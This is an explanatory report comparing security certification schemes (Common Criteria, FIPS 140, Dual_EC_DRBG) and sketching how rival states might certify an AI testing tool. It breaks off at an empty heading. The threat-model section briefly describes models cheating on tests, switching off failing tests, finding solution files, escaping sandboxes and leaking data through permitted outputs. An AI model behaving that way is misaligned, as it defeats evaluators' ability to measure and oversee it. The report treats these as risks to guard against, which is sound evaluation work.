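Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stopped issuing certificates in October 2019, partly because of doubts about the value of evaluating individual products. According to the announcement on the Common Criteria site, there was also little demand for certification from British buyers and developers, and after reviewing its services the NCSC concluded that running a national scheme was no longer an appropriate use of its resources.

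The NCSC stayed in the arrangement as a consuming participant and promised to keep helping to write collaborative protection profiles for technologies that interested it, so Britain could still influence what laboratories abroad checked for without paying for its own scheme.

New Zealand, which had run a joint certification body with Australia, made a similar change effective from October 2021. It gave up its authorising status to reflect how much work it was contributing. Neither country complained that foreign certificates were untrustworthy.

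A state that takes this route saves money but may gradually lose people with first-hand experience of evaluations. That loss hardly matters if the state is buying Dutch firewalls. It would matter more if the state had to judge a rival's certificate for an AI testing tool, because it would need staff who could read the certification report and notice what was missing. An AI agreement might also need only a few certified tools, which would give a specialised laboratory little work to sustain it, whereas firewalls have thousands of buyers.

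### China and Russia

China uses the Common Criteria without belonging to the CCRA. Its national standard, GB/T 18336, is a Chinese version of ISO/IEC 15408, and a 2024 revision aligned it with the 2022 international edition. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which is voluntary unless another rule refers to it. Chinese laboratories evaluate products against GB/T 18336 at the same assurance levels as laboratories elsewhere.

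In 2008 China announced that 13 kinds of security product, including firewalls and smart-card operating systems, would need a Chinese certificate before they could be sold there. Foreign governments and companies objected, partly for fear of having to hand over source code and encryption details. China delayed the rules by a year and then applied them only to government purchases. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, brought back a broader requirement. Important network equipment, such as large routers, and specialised security products must meet compulsory national standards, and an approved Chinese institution must certify or test them before sale. A certificate from a CCRA member does not replace this step.

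Evaluators in Beijing and Bonn can work from nearly the same catalogue of requirements, and each could understand a security target written for the other. Yet neither system recognises the other's certificates. This suggests that writing a common standard for AI testing tools, though hard, might be easier than securing mutual recognition.

China could in theory join the CCRA without changing its law. Article 3 would allow it to refuse any certificate that conflicted with its own compulsory scheme, much as India keeps separate rules for telecom equipment. Membership on those terms would add little to what China has now.

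Russia has also adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, GOST R ISO/IEC 15408, and builds its own requirements around it. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) certifies most security products for government use, and the FSB, the domestic security service, handles cryptography. FSTEC has published protection profiles for products such as firewalls and antivirus software. For more sensitive uses, its certification includes a search of the source code for "undeclared capabilities", meaning undocumented functions.

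An accepting state would want such a search of a foreign AI testing tool, but the search would worry the state that supplied the tool. In October 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a company with ties to the Russian military review the code of ArcSight, a program for detecting cyberattacks, in order to sell the program to the Russian public sector. The Pentagon used ArcSight to guard its own networks. Hewlett Packard Enterprise replied that it had supervised the review at a site outside Russia and that no code had left the premises. Former American officials and security experts worried that the reviewers could still have found weaknesses that would help an attacker.

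Rival states that wanted to examine each other's AI testing tools would face the same difficulty. Reviewers who see too little can't rule out a hidden function, but if they see everything, they may find a flaw and keep it to themselves. The problem would be less serious for a tool whose code was already public, such as Inspect, because a private review would give neither side an advantage.

### Huawei's certificates

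Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment, has gone further than most companies to earn trust through certification. China is not in the CCRA, but a company based anywhere can apply to any member's scheme. Spain's certification body has certified Huawei products. In the Netherlands, TrustCB, which issues certificates under the Dutch scheme, has listed the software for a series of Huawei's wireless network controllers as under evaluation at EAL4, with additional requirements for handling flaws. It also lists a Huawei protection profile for operating systems that control vehicles. If such a profile were widely adopted, evaluators would measure other companies' products against requirements that Huawei had written.

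Under the CCRA, the other members should recognise the Spanish certificates up to the usual ceiling, but several have excluded Huawei from important markets. A 2018 American law barred federal agencies from buying its equipment. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and that October Sweden's telecom regulator banned the company from the country's new 5G networks. Sweden was an authorising participant at the time, and the United States still is.

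These governments' main concern was that China's government could compel Huawei to help it, whatever the equipment was like when a Spanish laboratory examined it. They did not need to show that the laboratory had made a mistake. A certificate applies to one version in one configuration, but operators often install new software on their networks, and even a perfect evaluation could not cover future updates.

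The British decision also had a technical basis. A dedicated centre in Britain had spent years examining Huawei's products in far more depth than an ordinary evaluation would. But in May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident about equipment built with replacement chips.

The bans do not clearly show how much a certificate is worth. They came during a trade conflict between the United States and China, American officials pressed their allies to act, and governments might have been stricter or quicker if Huawei had had no certificates. Companies also continue to pay for evaluations, presumably because some customers value the result. However, nothing suggests that a certificate changed the mind of a government that already distrusted Huawei because it was Chinese.

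An AI testing tool from a rival state would have Huawei's problem, and probably a worse version of it, since Huawei is at least a company that could lose customers. The tool's users could reduce the danger from updates by agreeing to run one fixed version, on machines with no outside connection, until both sides had approved a replacement. Telecom operators can't do that with a live network, but users of a tool that runs a few times a year could. The drawback is that its test tasks would become outdated as AI models improved.

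## FIPS 140: two governments validating together

CCRA members issue separate certificates and then decide how far to rely on each other's. The United States and Canada work more closely on cryptography. Since July 1995 they have jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which reviews each product once and publishes a single list for both countries.

The programme validates cryptographic modules against FIPS 140, a US Federal Information Processing Standard. A module is the part of a product that encrypts data, creates keys or signs messages. It may be a software library, a chip or a whole device. To validate a module, government reviewers examine a laboratory's report on it and, if satisfied, issue a certificate. The reviewers come from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a branch of Canada's signals intelligence agency.

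Under the CMVP, Canadian and American officials issue certificates together. Under mutual recognition, by contrast, one state accepts a decision that another has already made. Canadian officials can therefore question the laboratory before a certificate is issued, whereas a CCRA member usually sees only the public report.

Before 1995, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), there were no standard requirements for encryption products, so each government office had to assess them itself and vendors had to support every assessment. Federal agencies in the United States and Canada now accept the programme's certificates for sensitive but unclassified information. American agencies must use validated modules wherever they need cryptography. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, data encrypted with an unvalidated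 module counts as unprotected plain text. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security takes the same view but only recommends validated products.

### From laboratory to certificate

The developer chooses and pays an accredited laboratory, as it would under the Common Criteria. NVLAP, the NIST programme that suspended SysTest Labs, accredits the laboratories. The Canadian Centre also sends prospective laboratories to NVLAP, so Canada relies on an American body for this step.

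The CMVP looks more closely at laboratories than the CCRA's visiting experts do. Its staff join NVLAP's on-site assessment and set an exam of about 100 questions, which testers normally have to pass again every four years. They may also ask an applicant laboratory to test a sample module, then judge the laboratory's competence from its report.

Laboratories work from a list of assertions, statements that must be true of a module at a given security level. For each one, the developer must supply specified evidence and the tester must carry out specified checks. For example, an assertion might be that the module can erase its secret keys. The developer would explain how, and the tester would trigger the erasure and confirm that the keys were gone. Testers also review the source code, which Common Criteria evaluators do not normally see below EAL4. For physical tests, NIST suggests tools such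 as craft knives, dentists' picks, chisels and a heat gun.

If the module passes, the laboratory normally submits its report to both governments. Reviewers send back comments, the laboratory answers them after consulting the developer, and this continues until the reviewers have no more questions. The CMVP can drop a module whose review is unfinished after two years. When a review is complete, the CMVP adds the module to the public list, and both governments sign a monthly document covering all the new certificates.

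Laboratories receive penalty points for poor work. A basic procedural error adds one point, and submitting a module with a security flaw can add five. At 12 points within two years, the CMVP recommends that NVLAP suspend the laboratory. Reviewers can penalise a single bad report, so the points probably deter carelessness better than the rarely used threat of losing a Common Criteria licence, though they don't address flaws that the reviewers also miss.

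The complaints process is less reassuring. If an outsider believes that a validated module breaks the rules, the CMVP first asks the laboratory that tested the module whether its own work was wrong. The two governments then decide.

### Security levels and what they leave out

FIPS 140's four security levels describe how much protection a module has, whereas an EAL describes how deeply a laboratory examined a product.

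| Level | Main protections | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, with no special physical protection | Encryption software on an ordinary computer |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and access according to the user's role | Equipment in an office that staff can inspect |
| 3 | A stronger enclosure that erases secrets if someone opens it, and access for identified individuals | A device holding a bank's or website's signing keys |
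| 4 | Detection of attempts to break in from any side, and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages | A device in a place with no guards |

A module gets a rating in each of 11 areas and an overall rating. The Canadian Centre warns buyers that the overall rating is not necessarily the most important one. For example, resistance to tampering would matter more if an AI testing tool ran on a machine in the other state's data centre than if it ran on its owner's premises.

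The standard has no requirements on a module's supply chain or on who owns the vendor, so the CMVP does not assess either. NIST's list of modules in process on 24 November 2026 included software from two Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision. The 2018 American law that barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment also restricts their purchases of Hikvision's surveillance cameras. NIST and its Canadian partner can still validate Hikvision's module, because others decide whether to buy it.

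Rival states might find that separation useful, because a government could agree that a foreign AI testing tool met the technical requirements without having to say it trusted the maker. As with Huawei, though, the certificate would not settle doubts about the maker's intentions.

### One ISO standard, several national programmes

FIPS 140-2 contained its own requirements. Its successor, FIPS 140-3, took effect in September 2019 and instead refers to two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for the tests. The CMVP began accepting modules under FIPS 140-3 a year later.

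Other countries use the same international standards. Japan's programme, run by its Information-technology Promotion Agency, has adopted them as Japanese standards. South Korea has too, and its National Intelligence Service oversees validation. China based its requirements for cryptographic modules, GM/T 0028, on ISO/IEC 19790. But a certificate from any of these programmes does not by itself put a module on the American and Canadian list.

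This is partly because the ISO standards allow each validation authority to replace whole annexes, as NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* describes. NIST has substituted its own lists of approved algorithms, methods of key creation and authentication, and tests against non-invasive attacks. It can also add or remove individual test instructions. China's programme requires Chinese algorithms such as SM2 and SM4, and South Korea has long built its programme around Korean ciphers such as ARIA. A module could therefore pass in China and fail in the United States even if both laboratories tested it correctly.

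The CMVP accepts tests from laboratories abroad, but its two governments make the validation decisions. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a talk from the testing company Lightship Security, reports that there were 23 laboratories worldwide in October 2025. NVLAP has accredited laboratories outside North America, including in Germany, Spain, Japan and Taiwan. They have to correspond with the programme in English, and their reports go to the same reviewers as everyone else's.

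### Tests with known answers, and matters of judgement

Before the CMVP validates a module, the laboratory has to test the module's algorithms separately. For AES, the most widely used method of encryption, the standard allows only one correct result for a given key and block of data. A server sends the module many keys and blocks and compares its results with the correct ones, so nobody has to judge the module. Developers can practise on a free demonstration server, according to Lawlor.

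Even states that distrust each other should be able to accept results like these. Each state can write its own version of AES from the published standard, calculate the answers and repeat the test, without needing the developer's source code or having to trust the foreign laboratory's skill. If the two states get different results, at least one has made an error, and they can find it by working through a single example.

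The method has limits. A module could be designed to recognise the test and behave differently afterwards, so each state has to check that the tested version is the one in use. Random-number generators are also harder to test because their output should be unpredictable. The tester supplies the starting values, which makes the output predictable, and checks that the generator follows its formula. This does not show whether the starting values will be random in real use, so the CMVP separately assesses the source of randomness, using collected samples and a description of how the source works.

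Reviewing the rest of the module takes more judgement. The developer decides where the module's boundary lies, and the reviewers must decide whether the evidence covers everything inside it. After an update, the laboratory must judge whether the change affects security. Competent people can disagree about that, and anyone settling the disagreement would need to see the code.

Important code can also lie outside the boundary. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, an Unmitigated Risk essay by an adviser to the security company Binarly, gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts many devices and sometimes checks that their software is genuine. Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot handled files before and during that check, although the cryptography was sound. Several validated modules depend on versions of U-Boot that their makers have altered, and the public records don't show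 which flaws those versions contain.

Meeting a requirement can even introduce a flaw. FIPS 140 requires modules to test themselves when they start. Yubico disclosed in 2019 that, in one validated series of YubiKeys, predictable data from those tests ended up in the first random values the device used. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that this made the certified key weaker than the ordinary model.

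Both kinds of check would apply to an AI testing tool. Two states could run its scorer on the same stored answers and compare the scores, at least if the scorer follows fixed rules. They would still have to judge whether the tasks would reveal a dangerous ability, because matching scores would not settle that.

### When only one government reviews the report

Normally both governments can review a report. NIST's manual makes an exception for rare cases in which a country's laws or other unusual circumstances prevent it from sending product information abroad. That country then reviews the module alone and presents the certificate to its partner for signature "where applicable". A partner that signs relies on a review it did not carry out, much as a CCRA member does.

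Canada does not sign certificates for products under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American export rules for military technology. The laboratory sends its report only to NIST, and only NIST's staff review it. The space for the Canadian signature is marked "Not Applicable – ITAR". The public list omits the vendor and module names and gives only basic details, such as the certificate number, the level, the dates and the laboratory. NIST receives a confidential security policy in place of the usual public one.

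The United States and Canada are close allies and have run this programme together for three decades, but their joint review still excludes military secrets. Rival states would exclude much more, especially test tasks about weapons or cyberattacks. If an AI agreement copied the American exception, one side could review the most important tests alone.

### Waiting for a certificate

According to NIST, the CMVP had validated more than 5,000 modules by April 2026, and more than 1,000 certificates were active. Lawlor estimated in 2025 that only about 15 people worked on the whole programme.

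The move to FIPS 140-3 overwhelmed the government reviewers. By February 2024, only 19 modules had completed validation under the new version, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. That June, the CMVP introduced interim validations for modules submitted before 2024. These certificates last two years instead of five, and the reviewers issue them faster by relying more on the laboratory and supervising less. A developer can later convert an interim certificate to a full one by submitting more material.

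NIST says interim validations have greatly sped up the work, but Lawlor, whose company depends on the queue, saw no significant reduction in waiting times. As of autumn 2025, a typical Level 1 validation took about a year, although testing took two to four months.

The backlog has shrunk since then. On 24 September 2025 there were 236 modules in process. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 217 on 10 August 2026, and NIST listed 182 on 24 November. More encouragingly, only 12 entries in the November list were waiting for a review to begin, and eight of them had reached that stage within the previous month. The other four were storage products from SK hynix that had been waiting since 2025. Most of the remaining modules were under review or going through rounds of comments. The CMVP had hoped to have no queue by mid-2026 and seems to have come close a few months late.

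The programme moved the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies can keep using those modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones. In June, the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC) had warned in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the change "presents a challenge" for its testing work. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records at the start of December, so the number of active certificates has probably fallen below the 1,000 that NIST reported in April.

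Even with a shorter queue, certificates arrive long after the software. In April 2025, OpenSSL, a free library that many products use for encryption, added two methods designed to resist quantum computers. The certificate covering them came about 19 months later, in November 2026. Vendors then had to build the validated version into their products. An AI testing tool delayed by 19 months would reach users with tasks written for much weaker models.

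NIST hopes to save time through automation. NIST (2025) called the current process "heavily manual" and too slow to keep up with the industry. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which laboratories submit evidence in a standard, machine-readable format. The project separates checks of the developer's documents from tests of the working module. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several laboratories took part. atsec's *Embracing ACMVP at a Crossroads* argues that staff cuts at NIST have made the project more urgent.

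Automation should help most with incomplete forms and repeated tests, which use up reviewers' time. Somebody still has to decide whether a developer's explanation is convincing. AI may take over some of that work too, but two rival states would then have to agree on which AI to trust with it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Laboratories and certifiers can all do their jobs correctly and still approve something unsafe if the standard is flawed. This appears to have happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST published as an approved method in 2006. The NSA had promoted it and supplied two of the fixed values it uses.

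Those values are points on an elliptic curve, called *P* and *Q*. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator also holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes

*s′ = x(s · P)* and *r = x(s′ · Q)*,

where *x* stands for the first coordinate of a point. It keeps *s′* as its new secret and outputs *r* without the first 16 bits.

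Now suppose that somebody knows a number *e* for which *P = e · Q*. This person sees the output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and so recovers the point *s′ · Q*. Multiplying that point by *e* gives

*e · s′ · Q = s′ · P*,

and the first coordinate of *s′ · P* is the generator's next secret. A little more output shows which of the guesses was right. The attacker can then predict every later number, including those that a device uses as encryption keys. Anyone without *e* gains nothing from the output.

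Whoever picks the points can easily pick *Q* and *e* first and calculate *P* from them. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They did not accuse anyone of doing this, but the standard had no convincing explanation of where the points came from. In September 2013, newspapers reported from documents leaked by Edward Snowden that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The New York Times connected this to Dual_EC_DRBG, though nobody has published proof that the NSA knew *e*. After these reports, NIST advised against using the generator and removed it from the final standard in 2015.

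Algorithm tests offered no protection. They checked whether a module produced the numbers that the formula and the approved points required, and a module that did so correctly was still fully open to anyone who knew *e*. Under the standard, developers who wanted FIPS 140 certification had to use the listed points or generate others by a set procedure, so a suspicious developer could avoid the listed points with extra work.

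The tests also missed an ordinary mistake. In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers announced that a bug prevented their validated version of Dual_EC_DRBG from working at all in normal use. The code had passed the algorithm tests and the laboratory's examination, and nobody had noticed the bug, presumably because nobody was using the generator.

Canada did not catch the problem either, and may have contributed to it. ISO had included the same generator in an international standard. The New York Times reported that, according to a leaked NSA memo, Canada's signals intelligence agency ran the drafting of that standard, and the NSA became the sole editor after some behind-the-scenes persuasion of the Canadians. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is now part of that agency. If the account is accurate, Canada co-signed the certificates but added little independent scrutiny of the standard.

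A rival government would have had a much stronger reason to ask where the points came from. Joint validation might therefore be better at catching this kind of flaw when the governments are rivals than when they are allies, if both have the necessary experts. Both would also have reason to close such a hole, since its maker cannot be sure of being the only one able to exploit it. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a different *Q*. In 2012, an intruder replaced that point with another, which could let whoever had chosen it read encrypted traffic. Juniper disclosed the change only in December 2015.

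Publishing the standard did help, because Shumow and Ferguson found the weakness from the public text alone, about a year after it came out. NIST did not remove the generator from its standard until 2015. Rival states could also publish the requirements for an AI testing tool and invite outsiders to attack them. They would have to keep some of its test tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers.

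## What certifying an AI testing tool would involve

Requirements for an AI testing tool would normally go into a protection profile, but nobody seems to have written one for testing tools or any other AI product. The collaborative profiles announced on the Common Criteria news page up to December 2025 covered printers, databases, drive encryption, biometric sensors and ordinary application software, but not AI. A national scheme could have written an AI profile without announcing it there. However, one AI product that includes a testing tool does have a certificate.

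### Huawei's certified testing tool

MindSpore is Huawei's open-source software for building and running AI models. Its MindArmour component attacks image-recognition models to test how easily an opponent could fool them, and can retrain them to resist. The Dutch laboratory SGS Brightsight evaluated version 1.2 at EAL2, with an extra requirement on flaw reports (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022, *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2*). MindSpore's own website called the resulting certificate the world's first Common Criteria certificate for an AI framework. Version 1.9 received an EAL4 certificate in April 2024.

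The standard's catalogue has no requirements for attacking neural networks, so Huawei wrote its own. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) defines a new class called "Artificial Intelligence", in which each requirement is a change in a model's accuracy on a public set of images. For example, a small network that reads handwritten digits normally gets 98.73% of them right. MindArmour alters the images slightly, so that a person would still read them correctly but the network often would not. After one such attack Huawei measured an accuracy of *x* = 0.3766, and it set the pass mark at

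*x + (1 − x) · 0.2 = 0.5013*.

The attack function therefore passes if it pushes the network's accuracy below about 50%.

Huawei set the pass marks for hardening in a similar way. One attack reduced a larger network's accuracy on small photographs from 94.93% to zero. After hardening, the network classified 43.55% of the attacked photographs correctly, and the pass mark is four-fifths of that, or 34.84%. A hardened model can therefore pass while misclassifying nearly two-thirds of the attacked photographs.

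In six weeks of testing, the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests and tried the altered images on other models. They also attacked the hardened models with images from other AI frameworks and found no exploitable weakness (Brown, 2024, *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*). But the pass marks came from Huawei's own results, with some room for error, so the evaluators confirmed only that they could roughly reproduce those results. They did not try to determine whether a model that withstands MindArmour would also withstand newer attack methods.

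### A profile for two rival states

Two rival states that want a profile for a tool to test both sides' models could base its general structure on AppSW-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Application Software* (2022), which an international technical community wrote for ordinary programs. A developer could probably certify an AI testing tool under that profile today. The profile covers stored passwords, network connections and updates, but it has no requirements for the scores a testing tool produces.

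The new profile would protect three assets. One is the model under test, including its weights and its answers. Another is the set of tasks, with the marking guidance. The last is the scores, together with the logs behind them. The main threats to these assets are:

- The tool copies the model's weights or answers to somebody who should not have them.
- The tool recognises whose model it is testing and marks it more harshly or more leniently.
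- Somebody changes the scores or the logs after a run.
- A developer obtains the tasks and trains a model on them.
- Somebody replaces the tool with an altered version.
- The model under test cheats, or breaks out of its sandbox.

Profiles for ordinary software have no equivalent of a model that cheats on its tests, because what a product measures does not usually try to influence the result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns testers that models may look up answers online, switch off tests they are failing, or find solution files left in the test environment.

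The assumptions would also differ. AppSW-iTC's profile assumes a trustworthy computer and an administrator who follows the rules, but neither is safe to assume if the computer belongs to the state under inspection. The two states would instead have to assume that both had inspected the machine, that it had no outside connection, that nobody could administer it alone, and that the host had loaded the right model. The International Network notes that compressed weights or faulty server settings can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect from overall results. This refers to honest mistakes, but a host could weaken a model on purpose in the same way.

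Six requirements would address most of the threats. The table's EAL2 column lists checks that a laboratory could do without reading the source code.

| Requirement | Possible check at EAL2 | Further check at EAL4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs of every input, answer, action and mark, with all settings | Compare the log of a trial run with a separate recording of the same run | Read the code for actions that bypass the log |
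| Scores and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed | Change, delete and reorder records, and see whether the tool reports it | Study how the tool creates and protects its records |
| No undeclared outputs | Watch the network and the disks during trial runs | Read the code for functions that start only under certain conditions |
| Equal marking of equal answers | Submit the same stored answers under different model names | Read the scorer's code for special cases |
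| Isolation of the model from the answers, the scorer and the logs | Try known ways out of the sandbox | Search for new ways out, assuming a stronger attacker |
| Only versions that both states have approved can run | Try to install an altered or outdated version | Confirm that the program was built from the reviewed code |

The Common Criteria (2022) catalogue already has entries for some of these. FAU_GEN covers log creation, FDP_SDI covers the integrity of stored data, and FDP_IFC, which TNOR Guard also used, covers the control of information flow. For equal marking, the states would probably have to write a new requirement, as Huawei did.

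Protecting the logs is technically the easiest. The tool can give each record a fingerprint that depends on the record before it,

*hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)*,

where *H* is a hash function, which turns any text into a short number that changes completely if the text changes. At the end of a run, both states write down the last fingerprint. Anyone who later alters a record changes every fingerprint after it, and the last one no longer matches.

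Undeclared outputs are much harder to rule out. AppSW-iTC's profile restricts a program to a list of permitted network connections, but the restriction does not apply when the program saves a file to a folder on another machine. A testing tool's profile would have to cover that case. The permitted outputs can also carry hidden information. A list of 1,000 pass-or-fail results holds at most 1,000 bits, which is far too little for a model's weights but more than enough for a 256-bit encryption key.

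The Common Criteria's scale for attack strength assumes human attackers, which is a problem when assessing isolation. A model that the states are testing for its hacking ability may have plenty of expertise and can try thousands of approaches in a weekend, so a sandbox that only withstands a "basic" attacker is unsuitable for testing it.

A laboratory could start work on all six requirements today. But rival states would care most about the EAL4 checks, which other members would not have to recognise unless the protection profile became a collaborative one.

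### Correct operation and valid measurement

All six requirements concern whether the tool works as documented. A tool could meet all of them and still lack what researchers call *construct validity*, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which members of the international network gave AI agents the same tasks in nine languages to see whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. On the tasks about sensitive information, one agent behaved safely 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. Canadian testers found that the agent was worse at operating the translated software, so it often failed to carry out the harmful instruction. They expected it to become less safe in Farsi as its abilities improved. The testing software had not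 malfunctioned, but anyone who took the score to mean that the agent was more cautious in Farsi would have been wrong.

A security certificate covers only correct operation because an evaluator needs something to compare the product with. The evaluator can check that the log records every answer by supplying a known answer and looking for it. But to check that a model scoring below 20% cannot break into a power station, the evaluator would have to know already what the model can do to power stations, which is what the states need the test to find out.

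If a developer can write new requirements, as Huawei's certificate suggests, the two states could write one for validity. The Common Criteria already covers measurement in one field, biometrics, where the technical community has published methods for fooling sensors with fake fingerprints, faces, eyes and veins. An evaluator can make a fake finger and count how often the sensor accepts it. An accuracy requirement works there because the evaluator knows the right answer independently of the product.

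An evaluator could similarly check a tool against older AI models whose abilities are well understood. If one model has broken into a realistic practice network and another has repeatedly failed to, a sound tool should rank the first higher. This check would expose a crudely rigged tool, but it would be weaker evidence of how well the tool measures a new model, which may have abilities that none of the reference models had.

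Developers could also follow a checklist, such as the one in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The review warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the ability it is meant to measure can lead to misleading claims and bad policy. The International Network asks testers to define the ability precisely, justify their choice of tasks and state what the test leaves out. A laboratory could confirm that a developer had written all this down, but judging whether the reasons were sound would take experts in hacking or biology, and experts from rival states might disagree.

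Reputable measures of the same thing can also produce different results. Suppose one state ranked models by a standard set of exam questions and the other by practical tasks that experts marked by hand. The two states could disagree about which model was stronger even if both states' software worked correctly.

### Scores that vary between runs and settings

Under the CCRA, deeper recognition depends on laboratories in different countries getting the same results. The network's joint exercises show how hard that is with AI models, even for governments that want to agree.

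In the pilot, from October to November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same openly available model, Llama 3.1 405B. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), all three used a well-known set of school maths problems, showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The United States measured 96.4%, Britain 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to the way the software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

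Nobody had tried to mislead anyone, and the teams resolved the matter by showing one another everything. A gap of that size between rivals could look like rigging, and both sides might be unwilling to open their logs to prove otherwise.

The teams' scores differed more on a reading test, and the difference was not due to a bug. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions to the model and scored 82.7 out of 100. The Singaporean and British teams used basic instructions and scored 77.5 and 73.3.

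The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examines nine of the languages in detail, including Cantonese and Telugu.

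The third was the largest, and the network published its results in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, which used 156 tasks in each language. Britain led a separate strand on hacking, in which Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 79 tasks from Intercode and 40 much harder, professional-level tasks from Cybench. The models attempted each task ten times while the testers varied one setting after another.

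Seah and colleagues report that one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others. For the other model the number was 39. Whether the model "can" do such a task depends on how the tester counts. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*.

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Its average success rate would make it look weak, but an attacker who can retry without being caught would care more about the 89%.

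Most of the settings mattered little. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text the model could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes, though stronger models might make better use of a higher limit. The choice of test, Intercode or Cybench, had by far the largest effect, although both measure hacking ability. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, made one of the two models perform worse, but the report names a different model in its analysis than in its list of key findings.

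Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, also affected the results. A keyword search found signs of these faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have made the models look less capable than they were.

A profile could reduce the variation between laboratories' scores by fixing the settings, the number of attempts and the method of counting. Some variation would remain, because a model's answers can differ even at a temperature of zero, for instance when a server processes several requests together. The profile could allow for this by requiring two laboratories' scores to agree within a stated margin.

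Fixed settings can, however, understate a model's abilities. The International Network recommends that testers always mark answers in the same way, but it accepts that they may need different instructions for different models to find out what each can do. The American team's extra work on the reading test raised its score almost ten points above Britain's. Requiring every laboratory to use the same plain instructions would make scores more consistent, but it could miss a dangerous ability that somewhat better instructions would have revealed.

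### Tasks that must stay secret and open to inspection

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers, but a state that accepts a foreign tool will want to know that the hidden tasks are fair. The network's members have not agreed on how much testers should disclose. Canada's institute argues that testers should be open about aims and methods but keep data on weapons and cyberattacks secret, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

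A laboratory could inspect a random sample. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 tasks and the developer has rigged 50 of them, perhaps by giving the wrong answer in the marking guidance. An inspector who reads 60 tasks drawn at random has a chance of about *1 − 0.95⁶⁰*, or 95%, of finding at least one rigged task. The states could then discard those 60 and use the rest, which the inspector has not seen. Testers already do something similar when they adjust their instructions on one set of tasks and keep another, typically 20% to 30% of the total, for the final score.

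Sampling reveals only faults that an expert can see by reading a task. An inspector cannot tell from the wording whether a developer has already trained on the task. If the developer's government wrote the tasks, it could have given them to its own companies first. Inspectors can also leak tasks, and the risk grows with each additional state that sends inspectors. The two states could each write half the pool and keep that half secret from the other's developers, but each would then have to trust the other's half after reading only a sample of it.

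### Tools that change faster than certificates

Huawei drafted the first version of its security target for MindSpore 1.9 in July 2022, basing it on the target for version 1.2, and received the certificate 21 months later. The certificate is valid until April 2029, according to sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.9*.

AI testers change their tools far more quickly. During the third joint exercise, they rewrote the instructions for the AI models that marked the results, because the first set described only ways to fail. They also repaired some of the simulated software after trial runs. Each of these changes would have altered a certified product. The tests also become outdated. In the 2024 pilot, the institutes chose the maths and reading tests knowing that the best models had probably already reached the top of the scale.

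The states could certify the parts of the tool that stay the same, such as the logs, the sandbox and the protection of scores, and approve each new set of tasks separately. The International Network already recommends building tests from interchangeable parts and numbering versions to distinguish bug fixes from design changes. This numbering resembles the Common Criteria's distinction between minor and major changes.

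A small change to the code can have a large effect on the scores. Singapore's corrections in the pilot would probably have counted as bug fixes, yet they raised the model's score by more than six points. Changes to a testing tool would therefore have to be classed as large or small by their effect on the scores. The laboratory could run the old and new versions on the same stored answers and treat any difference in the scores as a large change. Stored answers would not reveal a change in how the tool questions the model, so the laboratory would also have to rerun some reference models.

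### AI models as graders

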